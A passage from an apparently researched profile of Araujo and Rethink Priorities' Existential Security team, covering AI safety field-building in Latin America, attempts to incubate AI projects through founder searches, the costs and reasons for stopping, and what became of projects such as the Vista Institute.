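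Later events have only partly supported the advice. The Brazilian researcher's 2026 survey describes the AI safety group in Buenos Aires as probably the region's largest, with a couple of hundred members. It offers courses, a six-month paid scholarship, and weekly workshops where people reproduce recent research in code, and its members now publish papers. This progression from training to research is close to what Araujo recommended. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026) describes a smaller success in Colombia, where 14 of the 16 participants who answered a survey said they were trying to move into AI safety. Gelves told readers to treat that result with caution.

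But small training projects have not lasted well. Condor Camp and a well-known AI fellowship in Mexico City have both closed. The region still has no permanent laboratory for technical AI safety, few senior researchers, and one dominant foreign funder. That funder's two grants to Condor Camp alone total more than the survey's rough estimate of about $800,000 for all its spending on such work in the region, so the region may depend on it more than the survey suggests. Araujo advises organisers on how to earn trust, but says little about which institutions should employ people once they are trained. Even university-backed groups can be insecure. After students in Rio de Janeiro founded an AI safety group with the Condor Initiative's help, their university objected to the group's existence and temporarily withdrew its support.

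Waiting to approach policymakers may also have had a downside. By 2026 the region's AI bills all borrowed from the European Union's AI Act, and none dealt with the loss of control over AI systems. Earlier lobbying might have changed that, though it is hard to see who would have done it well in 2023, when the field in Brazil consisted largely of students.

There is a deeper disagreement about where trained people should work. The 2026 survey encourages Latin Americans to develop their own approach, for example by testing whether safety measures built for English fail in Portuguese. The Condor Initiative tried to connect Brazilians with the best opportunities anywhere, and Araujo now works at a foreign think tank. A reader in Chile replied to the survey that people there strongly prefer local projects, but that most of the best openings are in the United States, China, Britain or the EU. That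 is probably still true for a student choosing a first job, but leaving to take one of those openings deprives the home country of experienced people who might build something permanent.

### Separating his work from the team's

Much of the other work linked to Araujo was shared, or belonged to colleagues.

| Work | Araujo's part |
|---|---|
| Condor Camp | Co-founded and ran it, later advised it |
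| The post on LMIC | Wrote it in a personal capacity |
| Two memos urging caution | Wrote them |
| The 2022 scoring model | Helped to build it and to score the ideas |
| A rough list of scalable project ideas | Helped to compile it |
| About ten talks and workshops at EA conferences in 2022 | Led them with Snodin |
| Speedruns and the 2023 list of twenty ideas | Gave feedback; colleagues wrote them |

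The entry for the rough list is based on a forum comment in which Araujo said "we put together" the list for the team's work with founders. The comment shows that he contributed, but not how much. He and Zhang also occasionally helped people organising EA communities in Boston, Colombia and Mexico.

His forum comments from the period are mostly short and practical. He told donors that the team had room for more funding and pointed them to its speedruns and its survey of American attitudes to germ-killing ultraviolet light, presenting neither as his own. He also advised a prospective biology student on Brazilian universities.

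In a more substantial comment, from the older account, Araujo discussed Starsky Robotics, a driverless truck company that closed in 2020. He wrote that the company had cut the chance of a fatal accident from one in a thousand to one in a million, but that investors were more impressed by rivals whose trucks could change lanes. He feared that the same incentives would shape AI in general, with plenty of money for models that write convincingly and little for making sure they do not deceive people. The comment is a single paragraph and relies on one example, but in it he makes his own case about AI, which the team's posts do not show him doing.

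His colleagues' thanks are harder to interpret. The acknowledgement in the 2023 list covers the research as well as the post, which suggests he did more than skim the final draft. But researchers routinely thank people who comment on their work, including people who have no authority over it.

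## Finding founders and launching AI projects

In his review of 2022 for Rethink Priorities (2022), Zhang wrote that having a great founder who suits the project is one of the most important influences on whether a longtermist project succeeds. He thought the founder mattered even more when the team lacked the skills to run a pilot itself.

Araujo's team planned or tried four ways to launch projects: recruiting a founder for an existing idea, finding strong founders and then projects that suited them, employing people while they explored, and running projects in-house.

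### Four ways to get a project started

In the project-first approach, a team chooses an idea and then recruits a founder for it. This suits a team of researchers because they can use their research to decide what gets started, but the right founder may not exist or may be busy.

Zhang ran two searches for founders in 2022. For shelters against global catastrophes, he wrote planning documents, looked for a project lead and recommended two grants. One went to Tereza Fildrova, an architect in training who helped organise a weekend meeting on shelters, and the other to an anonymous possible founder who was testing whether the work suited him. Zhang said the shelters field had made noticeably less progress that year than he had hoped. He also looked for someone to start an early-warning forecasting centre and found a person he named only as Alex D, who began exploring the project with him. Neither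 search had produced an organisation by December.

The case for finding a founder before choosing an idea is that execution may matter as much as the idea. In the 2023 strategy published by Rethink Priorities, Snodin pointed out that an idea that looks better on paper can achieve nothing, or do harm, if someone executes it badly. The drawback is that the team may launch its tenth-best idea because that is the one the founder can carry out.

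Snodin also described "founders in residence", people whom Rethink Priorities would employ for 3 to 12 months while they explored a field and developed a project. A salary makes it less risky to leave another job, and founders who develop their own idea are more likely to feel ownership of it. But the employer pays them before any project exists and lends its name to people it cannot vet perfectly. The offer may also attract good researchers who are poor at building organisations. Shorter contracts and lower pay would reduce these problems but would also make the offer less attractive.

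A team that runs a project in-house doesn't have to search for a founder. Condor Camp began this way, as did Pathfinder, the careers service that Snodin founded with Claire Boine. By December 2022, Pathfinder had served or was serving 110 people. Snodin had by then stepped back for personal reasons, and the project continued without him, later taking the name Successif. Each project took up much of a researcher's year, so a team can start only a few this way before it runs out of researchers.

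Rethink Priorities set up its Special Projects team in 2022 partly because it considered operations one of its strengths, having grown from 1.5 full-time staff to nearly 50 in four years. It said at the launch that the team helped staff start projects inside the organisation and offered fiscal sponsorship to outsiders. Condor Camp later moved to fiscal sponsorship. One of the team's early projects was Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI.

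In 2023 Rethink Priorities told potential founders that it had a record of success with Condor Camp, Successif, Epoch and the Existential Risk Alliance. This was good evidence that it could support a young organisation, but much weaker evidence that the team could find a founder for an idea from its own list, because its staff had co-founded Condor Camp and Successif and outsiders led the other two.

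### The plan for 2023

Early in the year, the team considered hiring an experienced person to run a "Longtermist Incubator". In its call for candidates, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked for at least two years' experience leading a start-up, incubator or similar project, and predicted that such people would be hard to find. In the end, existing staff carried out the plan.

The Rethink Priorities strategy for April to October allocated 65% of the team's time to incubation and 25% to research on strategy, starting with questions about the EA movement. The remaining 10% was for urgent opportunities and projects that staff were especially keen on. The team aimed to write five detailed project plans by the end of June and launch one project by the end of October.

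The team would take the five plans to a summer meeting of entrepreneurs and executives organised by Mike McCormick. He was helping them start longtermist projects and needed good project ideas. The team would also spend a little time looking for exceptional founders and try to hire one or two founders in residence.

Araujo and Buhl were supposed to move to the strategy research in August. One of its questions was how cautious the movement should be about growing, which was close to the subject of the memo Araujo had written for the Summit on Existential Security.

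That research never started. On 12 June, five weeks after publishing the strategy, Snodin announced that he, Kraprayoon, Buhl and Araujo would work only on incubation, because the plan for it was already very ambitious for such a small team. They would also limit their work to AI, the field of most of their favourite ideas. Snodin added that the team had been following the plan since March, so it had two or three months of experience with it.

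The launch date soon slipped. In a Manifund (2023) request for money to hire a temporary research fellow, the team said it hoped to help launch one project by the end of November. It had found at least two ideas it was excited about. The first risk it listed was failing to find good founders.

### One founding team from 300 ideas

According to Snodin, the team seriously considered 19 ideas in 2023, of which four reached founder search and one had a founding team, due to start work in January 2024. The team ran a complete, formal search for only one project.

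That project was about careers in American AI policy. In its September advertisement, Rethink Priorities (2023) argued that people who wanted to do technical AI safety or governance research already had a fairly clear career path, while those who wanted to work directly on US policy did not. The founder would encourage university students worried about AI risk to become congressional staffers, officials or think-tank researchers. The first step would be a cheap pilot, perhaps a campus policy competition within three months.

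Full-time work paid $4,500 to $6,500 a month before tax. Snodin told a reader on Manifund that a research fellow at Rethink Priorities earned $69,000 a year, or $5,750 a month. A founder could expect about the same pay as a temporary junior researcher, and would also have to raise the money for everything after the pilot. Familiarity with US policy was desirable but not essential.

Rethink Priorities chose Coby Joseph and Aishwarya Saxena. Joseph had started a university-based nonprofit that raised $300,000 for charity over three years. Saxena was a lawyer with a doctorate who had worked on climate and nuclear law and run the legal side of a software start-up. They had never worked together, which Araujo listed among the risks in Manifund's *Field building in universities for AI policy careers in the US*.

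Araujo wrote that page to explain a $25,000 grant he was making to the project. The grant would pay for the venue, logistics and contractors at a pilot event. Rethink Priorities guaranteed up to $50,000 to cover salaries and support for up to four months. By then Araujo was a research manager at IAPS, so he had left the Existential Security team before the founders started.

He disclosed that the idea came from his old team's research, that Rethink Priorities sponsored both the project and his employer, and that he would help oversee the project alongside his manager, Peter Wildeford. He counted this oversight as a reason to make the grant, since he could steer the project more closely than most grantmakers. His oversight is also a reason to be cautious about his praise for the project. He said Rethink Priorities chose the founders through a competitive hiring process. The founders were to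 run the pilot, and he would advise on it and help govern it.

### What the launch cost

Snodin estimated that the incubation work took 2.5 FTE-years, counting his own team and, from August, roughly one full-time person from Special Projects. The main cost besides staff time was about $65,000 in starting funds for the new project.

Snodin estimated that five full-time people with similar skills would launch about two projects a year, extrapolating from one launch per 2.5 FTE-years. He rightly called this estimate "very rough". Assuming that launches happen at random at a steady rate, a 95% confidence interval based on a single launch runs from one launch in 20 years to 11 launches a year for a team of that size.

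The estimate also treats the January launch as certain, and even a launched project might not become a useful organisation. But the team had spent part of its time learning how to do the work and ranking ideas it could reuse, so a second launch might have been quicker.

At the team's 2022 costs of just under $160,000 per FTE-year, the labour cost about $400,000, and the starting pot brought the launch's total to about $460,000. The true figure may be higher. Rethink Priorities (2023) put its total spending for the year at about $11.4 million, with 10% going to existential security. That is about $1.1 million for a team of roughly five people, and at that rate the launch cost more than $600,000.

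The team also spent about 0.4 FTE-years on an AI advocacy project that grew out of the incubation work, and had run the project itself since June. Snodin counted it as a major result and said it had a positive effect on advocacy efforts. He didn't name the project or describe the effect, so it is hard to weigh the effect against the staff time.

### Why the team stopped

The team expected to launch its project only about two months late, and Snodin didn't think the delay reflected very badly on it. He was more worried about money. Funders had a higher bar than he had expected even after the FTX collapse, took longer to decide, and were more sceptical of incubation itself. When funding is tight, a new organisation may just compete with existing ones for the same grants, and slow decisions are harder on a project without reserves.

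The decision to focus on AI caused problems too. Snodin still thought it was right, but many AI projects had no product and no quick way to tell whether they were working, so ordinary business experience was less useful. Founders needed to know the field and the people in it, and to be strongly motivated to reduce extreme risks, because a badly run project could do real harm. Experienced entrepreneurs from outside the movement, whom the team had hoped to recruit, were therefore much less suitable. The team's own generalists also had less expertise relative to others in the field when working on AI than when working on preparing civilisation for disasters.

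Some of the AI ideas didn't need a new organisation. A new research agenda, for example, might only need an existing group willing to take it on.

Snodin's last main reason was that the pool of founders seemed weaker than he had expected. Few candidates for the policy careers project knew much about such careers, and sources such as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had fewer promising leads than he had hoped. This is the least convincing of his reasons because it is based mostly on one search, and the team couldn't offer much financial security, which Snodin acknowledged might have put off the most experienced people.

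He also listed several approaches that the team had not tried. It could have:

- reached out to traditional entrepreneurs and tried to bridge the cultural gap between them and the EA movement
- trained a group of potential founders together, as CE does, so that they could test how well they worked with one another
- put much more effort into persuading particular people to take on an idea
- looked hard for exceptional founders and shaped projects around them
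- given founders in residence 12-month contracts.

The last two closely resemble experiments in the April plan. The team therefore stopped after testing one version of incubation, with fairly junior staff, for eight months. Stopping was reasonable for a team struggling to raise money, but the test is only weak evidence against the other versions. A CE-style programme would at least have given two founders a chance to work together before they committed to a project.

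Several promising founders from within the movement had also asked for help unprompted, and the team had little to offer them. Snodin thought somebody should look into this. He advised most people who wanted to start an incubator to found something themselves first.

One commenter on his review suggested instead starting new projects inside larger think tanks, which already have staff, funds, contacts and a reputation. This would address several of Snodin's problems, but it would give established organisations more say over which ideas are tried. Fiscal sponsorship is a compromise in which founders keep control and the sponsor handles the administration, but founders still have to find most of the money and contacts themselves.

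### What became of the projects

The policy careers project almost certainly became the Vista Institute for AI Policy, where Saxena is a co-director. Rethink Priorities' *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* (2024) lists the institute among the projects that Special Projects supported in 2024. The institute later received a grant of $846,265, about 13 times the initial funding. Open Philanthropy's *The Vista Institute for AI Policy* describes it as an academic field-building organisation focused on AI law and policy.

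This differs considerably from the original plan. Vista runs courses and a workshop, and pays students and recent graduates to do research, often with law professors, according to Granted AI's *Vista Institute AI Policy Fellowship*, a directory entry that reproduces Vista's own description. It had at least seven fellows in autumn 2025. Several had already worked in AI policy or held fellowships in it, so Vista was probably advancing existing careers more often than starting new ones. The fellowships are also only indirectly connected to the jobs in Congress and federal agencies envisaged in the 2023 advertisement.

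The shift towards law makes sense with a lawyer in charge, and it supports Snodin's point that the founder can matter as much as the idea. It also brought the project close to another of the team's ideas, a proposal for attracting legal talent to AI governance. Snodin said in December 2023 that the team would publish this proposal soon, but it does not seem to have appeared, possibly because Vista had made it unnecessary.

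The team did publish a plan, *Project proposal*, for a group that would study how the situation in AI safety might change over about five years and work out how to prepare. The group would pass its recommendations to organisations trying to reduce existential risk from AI. The team doesn't seem to have launched it, but others did similar work. The research group Convergence Analysis made the case for such methods in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, as part of its own programme. The European think tank CFG later wrote AI scenarios and compared notes with Convergence Analysis and the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*. There is no sign that any of them got the idea from Rethink Priorities. Convergence Analysis' work at least fits Snodin's impression that existing groups could take up many of these ideas.

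### The team and its funding after 2023

In December 2023 the Existential Security team planned to look at running important projects itself while it considered its next steps, but it did not last much longer as a separate team. When a reader asked why nobody was listed under existential security any more, a leader at Rethink Priorities replied that the team's former members were working "under a new banner", which for Araujo and Kraprayoon was IAPS. Rethink Priorities' own work on AI and existential risk had moved to its Worldview Investigations team, and Special Projects was supporting more than 50 people on outside AI projects.

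Special Projects has lasted much longer than the incubator. By the end of 2025 it had supported 15 projects and received 195 expressions of interest in sponsorship, according to Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects*. The projects' direct costs came to $19.7 million. Its fees, which typically start at 14%, make the service self-financing. The incubator had no fee income and depended on donors who doubted the idea of an incubator.

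Rethink Priorities has since returned to incubation on a small scale. For 2026, it planned an AI Strategy team that would look for gaps in AI safety and help start projects to fill them, while IAPS was due to become fully independent. In September 2025, the new team had $15,000 and was seeking up to $525,000 more.

In December 2023, Snodin predicted that funding for AI projects would improve significantly in roughly one to two years. The evidence mostly supports him, though some of it is undated or falls outside that period. Vista's grant is the clearest example among the projects his team helped start. Spending by the projects that Special Projects supported also rose, from $5.1 million across 11 projects in 2023 to a forecast $6.45 million across seven in 2024. Average spending per project roughly doubled, so much of the extra money may have gone to already established groups.

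By 2026, far more money was also available for the careers that the team had wanted to encourage. Horizon (2026) offered participants in its AI policy career programme up to $100,000 each, more than the 2023 project's entire starting funds, for costs such as unpaid policy work or a move to Washington. The AI Strategy team's $15,000 suggests that the same was not true of funding for incubators.
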